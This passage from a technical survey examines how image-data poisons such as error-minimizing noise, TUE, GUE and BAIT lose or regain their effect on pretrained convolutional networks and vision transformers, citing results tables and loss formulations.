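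The adversarial poison is the main evidence for shared features. Its effect drops much more on the ViT than a general resistance of 3 to 9 points would explain, and convolutional networks show no similar drop. Research on test-time attacks also suggests that convolutional networks share fewer features with transformers than with each other. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that single-step noise made with a VGG-19 fooled four convolutional networks 23% to 34% of the time. It fooled three of five transformers only 11% to 13% of the time, but the other two 25% and 30%. The gap may therefore depend as much on the particular transformer as on the type of network.

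The random overlay loses a quarter of its effect on a ViT even though it contains no surrogate features, so the adversarial result isn't conclusive evidence that adversarial poisons rely on such features. Adversarial noise may also contain fine patterns that are hard for a ViT to track across crops.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to make the adversarial poison with both a ResNet and a ViT and test each version on both victims. Write $R(s,v)$ for the above-chance accuracy removed when the surrogate is $s$ and the victim is $v$, with $N$ for the ResNet and $V$ for the ViT. The advantage of matching surrogate and victim is

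$$I=\left[R(V,V)-R(N,V)\right]-\left[R(V,N)-R(N,N)\right]$$

If the ViT is simply harder to poison, or the ResNet makes stronger noise, these differences cancel and $I$ is close to zero. If the noise carries features shared mainly by models of the same architecture, $I$ should be clearly positive. No published comparison seems to include all four combinations for an adversarial poison with transformers trained from scratch. SVHN would be a good dataset for such a comparison because a ViT can match a ResNet-18 there on clean images.

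## What pretraining changes for transformers and convolutional networks

All the victim models so far started from random weights. In practice, people usually take a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own images. Most existing poisons do much less damage when the victim is pretrained, whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer.

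### The pattern loses its head start

The argument from learning order assumes random initial weights. A network that starts from scratch can reduce its loss quickly by using the noise, because it doesn't yet have the features it needs to recognize objects.

Pretraining gives the network features for recognizing objects. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a new linear layer on clean CIFAR-10 images, and reached 93.03% test accuracy. A pretrained network can therefore reduce its loss quickly using these features, and its gradients may then become too small for it to learn the noise.

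They also tested error-minimizing noise on a ResNet-18 pretrained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images. For networks with random starting weights, they used Huang and colleagues' 2021 results.

| Victim's weights | ResNet-18, clean → poisoned | Above-chance accuracy removed | ResNet-50, clean → poisoned | Above-chance accuracy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
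| Random start | 94.77% → 19.93% | 88% | 94.42% → 18.89% | 89% |
| Pretrained, all trainable | 95.22% → 68.79% | 31% | 95.09% → 66.05% | 34% |
| Pretrained, only last layer trainable | 89.71% → 82.16% | 9% | 93.03% → 85.15% | 9% |

Pretraining removed about two thirds of the poison's effect, and freezing the features removed most of the rest. Lu and colleagues appear to have made the noise for each victim model using a surrogate set up like it, so a mismatch between the two is unlikely to explain these reductions.

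### The relevance of the pretraining data

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested more poisons on networks pretrained on different datasets, fine-tuning all the weights at a learning rate of 0.001. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 victims. BAIT is their own poison.

| Poison | Random start | Pretrained on SVHN | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
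|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42% | 28.33% | 48.58% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18% | 37.91% | 60.88% | 74.46% |
| Synthetic separable | 13.54% | 38.53% | 60.64% | 54.20% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 49.00% | 82.26% | 82.72% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 15.55% | 27.05% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 9.75% | 20.58% | 14.40% |

The synthetic separable poison is made without a surrogate, and its patterns are just as simple when the victim is pretrained on ImageNet. Yet that victim keeps 54.20% accuracy, so the weakening can't come from a mismatch between a surrogate's features and the victim's.

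Using a pretrained surrogate to make the poison doesn't help much either. Accuracy under error-minimizing noise fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%, and accuracy under TUE hardly changed. The robust variant improved more, lowering accuracy from 74.46% to 56.08%. The small gains fit van Vlijmen and colleagues' finding that a trained surrogate can produce weak error-minimizing noise.

The content of the pretraining data seems to matter more than its size. Pretraining on house numbers, which have little in common with animals and vehicles, gave the least protection. CIFAR-100 protected the victim from some poisons about as well as ImageNet did, although it has only 50,000 training images to ImageNet's 1.3 million. The comparison is rough because the paper gives no clean accuracy for the middle two columns.

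GUE still reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.17%, but this result is fragile. Light JPEG compression (quality 90) raised the accuracy to 60.94%, and a pretrained ResNet-50 kept 71.42% accuracy without any compression.

### How BAIT overrides the photograph

BAIT ("Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets") ties the noise for each class to that class's label, even when the noise is added to a photograph of something else. For example, the noise for frogs must make the surrogate classify a photograph of a truck as a frog.

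A generator network produces noise for individual images, and the poisoner averages this noise over each class to get class-wise noise within 8/255.

1. Copy the surrogate, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Train the copy for one step on images that carry the noise of their own class, with their correct labels.
2. Put the noise of class $j$ on images of a different class $i$. Adjust the noise to lower the copy's loss for the label $j$.
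3. Train the surrogate itself for one step on images with the updated noise of their own class, then start again.

If $\theta'$ stands for the copy's weights after the first step, the noise solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f_{\theta'}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\right)\right],\qquad i\neq j$$

The trial step lets the poisoner adjust the noise based on what a victim would learn from it. Each released image has its own class's noise and keeps its correct label, so the targets are "incorrect" only for the photographs used in the second step.

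Li and colleagues make the targets harder in three stages, each lasting 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. The target is first the wrong class with the highest score, then a random wrong class, and finally the class with the lowest score. The pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two and 14.40% with all three.

On four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, BAIT restored most of the effect that the other poisons had lost. In each case, BAIT's surrogate had the same architecture as the victim.

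| Victim | Clean | Error-minimizing | Synthetic separable | TUE | BAIT | Above-chance accuracy removed, BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 54.20% | 82.72% | 14.40% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.48% | 57.54% | 65.00% | 85.68% | 14.82% | 94% |
| VGG-11 | 88.39% | 80.90% | 55.63% | 87.67% | 22.14% | 85% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.17% | 63.31% | 62.66% | 86.30% | 20.32% | 87% |

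In a separate test, they made all the noise with a ResNet-18 and added GoogLeNet and three transformers (Tiny-ViT, Swin-T and ViT-B/16) as victims. They report, with a chart, that BAIT clearly beat the earlier poisons across architectures, though the transformers were more resistant to poisons than the convolutional networks.

BAIT's objective resembles a test by Liu and colleagues, who moved error-minimizing noise from the photograph it was made for to a different one and found that victim models often did not follow it. Noise that depends so heavily on its photograph may be too weak to compete with a pretrained network's object features, but BAIT's noise has to work on any photograph.

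Pretraining the surrogate adds little to BAIT's effect. On CIFAR-100, BAIT reduced a pretrained ResNet-18 to 22.83% accuracy with a randomly initialized surrogate and to 20.77% with a pretrained one. This favours the simple-pattern explanation, since BAIT apparently works by strengthening the link between pattern and label rather than by copying features the victim already has. Some of BAIT's advantage may also come from its class-wise noise.

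BAIT still needs nearly all the training data to be poisoned. With 90% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 71.88% accuracy, slightly more than the 67.57% it reached when trained on only the clean 10%.

### Do pretrained layers filter out the noise?

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain the weakening differently in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. They argue that the early layers of a pretrained network respond mainly to the low frequencies that dominate photographs, so these layers suppress noise that has relatively more energy at higher frequencies.

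One experiment compared three starting points for a ResNet-18 victim: random weights, ordinary pretrained weights with the early layers frozen, and modified pretrained weights with the same layers frozen. In the modified pretraining, extra classifiers attached to the early layers forced those layers to separate the classes. With CIFAR-100 as the pretraining data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under error-minimizing noise was 18.47%, 57.71% and 72.04%, respectively. Under the autoregressive poison, it was 13.91%, 53.65% and 66.91%.

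Which layers are frozen makes a large difference. A victim trained on the autoregressive poison kept 79.27% accuracy when the first two of its four blocks were frozen, but only 12.41% when the last two were. (Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues report 64.05% for what seems to be nearly the same setup as the first.) Li and colleagues also found that freezing an early block made victims more resistant to several poisons, while freezing a late block made them less resistant. Poisons therefore seem to do much of their damage by changing the early layers.

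The evidence that those layers filter out the noise is less convincing. In a network with frozen early layers, the features of a clean image and its poisoned version had a cosine similarity above 0.98. But the images themselves are even more similar. If pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 31, and noise at right angles to it has a length of at most 1.74. Their cosine similarity is

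$$\frac{31}{\sqrt{31^2+1.74^2}}\approx 0.998$$

A linear model can still read the label from many poisoned images, so high similarity doesn't mean that the noise has become unreadable. Wang and colleagues found better evidence of filtering when they measured the relative size of the change in the features, which the frozen layers reduced. The modified pretraining can't show whether the layers filter the noise or make objects easier to recognize, because training layers to separate classes also makes objects easier to recognize.

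Their remedy, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, is a form of error-minimizing noise. In each round, the surrogate trains on the perturbed images while an extra penalty keeps its early layers close to those of a frozen reference network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\left(f'(x+\delta;\theta'),y\right)+\lambda\left\|G\left(g_{\theta'}(x+\delta)\right)-G\left(g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right)\right\|_F^2$$

Here $g$ gives the early layers' features, and the Gram matrix $G$ records which of their channels tend to respond together. The poisoner then adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's classification loss and resets the surrogate before the next batch. Since the surrogate's early layers behave like pretrained ones, the noise has to remain effective after passing through such layers.

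On CIFAR-10, this noise left an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with 32.96% accuracy, compared with 46.88% to 66.77% for seven earlier poisons. The noise was made with a ResNet-18, but it also left a ResNet-50 with 35.44% accuracy, a DenseNet-121 with 27.95% and a VGG-11 with 42.17%. All four victim models had frozen early layers.

One experiment supports the surrogate-based explanation. Noise computed with the victim's exact pretrained weights lowered the victim's accuracy to 28%, but accuracy was at least 45% when the victim started from other pretrained weights. For this noise, the surrogate and victim had to share learned features, not just an architecture.

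### Is it the transformer or its pretraining?

Comparisons between architectures often change several things at once. For example, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), a study of how to remove the influence of training data from trained networks, trains its ResNets from scratch for up to 300 epochs, but starts its ViTs from ImageNet weights and trains them for ten epochs on images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. If a poison did less damage to the ViTs in such an experiment, their architecture would be only one possible reason.

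In Li and colleagues' tests, transformers trained on poisoned data reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with TUE and over 80% on CIFAR-100 with GUE. Even with clean training, the best of the four convolutional networks in their main tests reached only 88.39% and 63.62% on these datasets.

Adjusting for clean accuracy removes most of this apparent difference. On CIFAR-10, TUE removed 1% to 2% of the pretrained convolutional networks' above-chance accuracy, so even if it did no damage to the transformers, architecture could explain an advantage of at most about two points. On CIFAR-100, GUE removed 3% to 13%, so the advantage could be at most 13 points.

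Architecture could matter more for error-minimizing noise and the synthetic separable poison, which still removed 10% to 42% of pretrained convolutional networks' above-chance accuracy on CIFAR-10. But Li and colleagues attribute the transformers' resistance to richer pretraining, and their experiment doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and architecture.

An older study of natural shortcuts did vary both. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. They measured each network's accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where it was least accurate.

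| Pretraining data | Small transformer | ResNet-50 of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, 1.3 million images | 46.7% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, 12.8 million images | 85.5% | 75.1% |

The transformer trailed by 17 points when pretrained on the smaller dataset and led by 10 when pretrained on the larger one. The augmentation also differed between the two pretraining runs, so the amount of data may not explain the whole reversal. Unlike a fully poisoned dataset, the bird training set included some images that did not follow the shortcut. Ghosal and colleagues found that transformers made many errors when such images were scarce.

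Input resolution is another possible cause. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224 pixels stretches it sevenfold, so a 16-pixel patch is only about 2.3 original pixels wide, too small to contain the autoregressive rule's three-pixel span. Li and colleagues don't state their input resolution. Their convolutional networks may have received the original small images, since their clean accuracy of 84% to 88% is well below the 95% that Lu and colleagues got from enlarged ones. If the transformers received enlarged images, resolution could account for some of the gap.

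Lu and colleagues tested a frozen ResNet-50 and a frozen ViT against a different kind of poison, which adds harmful images to a clean training set. With as many harmful images as clean ones, one such attack removed about 20% of each model's above-chance accuracy. The poisoner had access to the victim's features, so this doesn't measure transfer, but it provides no evidence that pretrained transformers are resistant in general.

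### The easiest feature depends on the starting point

These results contradict the claim that any network learns the pattern first. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on error-minimizing noise, its accuracy on the training data and on clean test images rose together. The network was learning about the objects while it fitted the poisoned images.

A narrower claim fits better, namely that a network relies on whatever is easiest to learn given the features it already has. When training starts from random weights, the added noise is often easiest to learn. After relevant pretraining, the object is more often easiest, even though the noise is just as linearly separable as before. Researchers could test this by starting from the same pretrained weights and comparing how many steps the network needs to learn the noise alone and the clean images alone. The poisons whose noise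 takes longest to learn should do the least damage.

A pretrained network can still come to rely on the noise later in training. During BAIT's optimization, the surrogate's accuracy on clean images rose at first and then fell towards chance, while its accuracy on the perturbed images kept rising. The noise was also changing, so the fall may be due to a stronger pattern as well as longer training.
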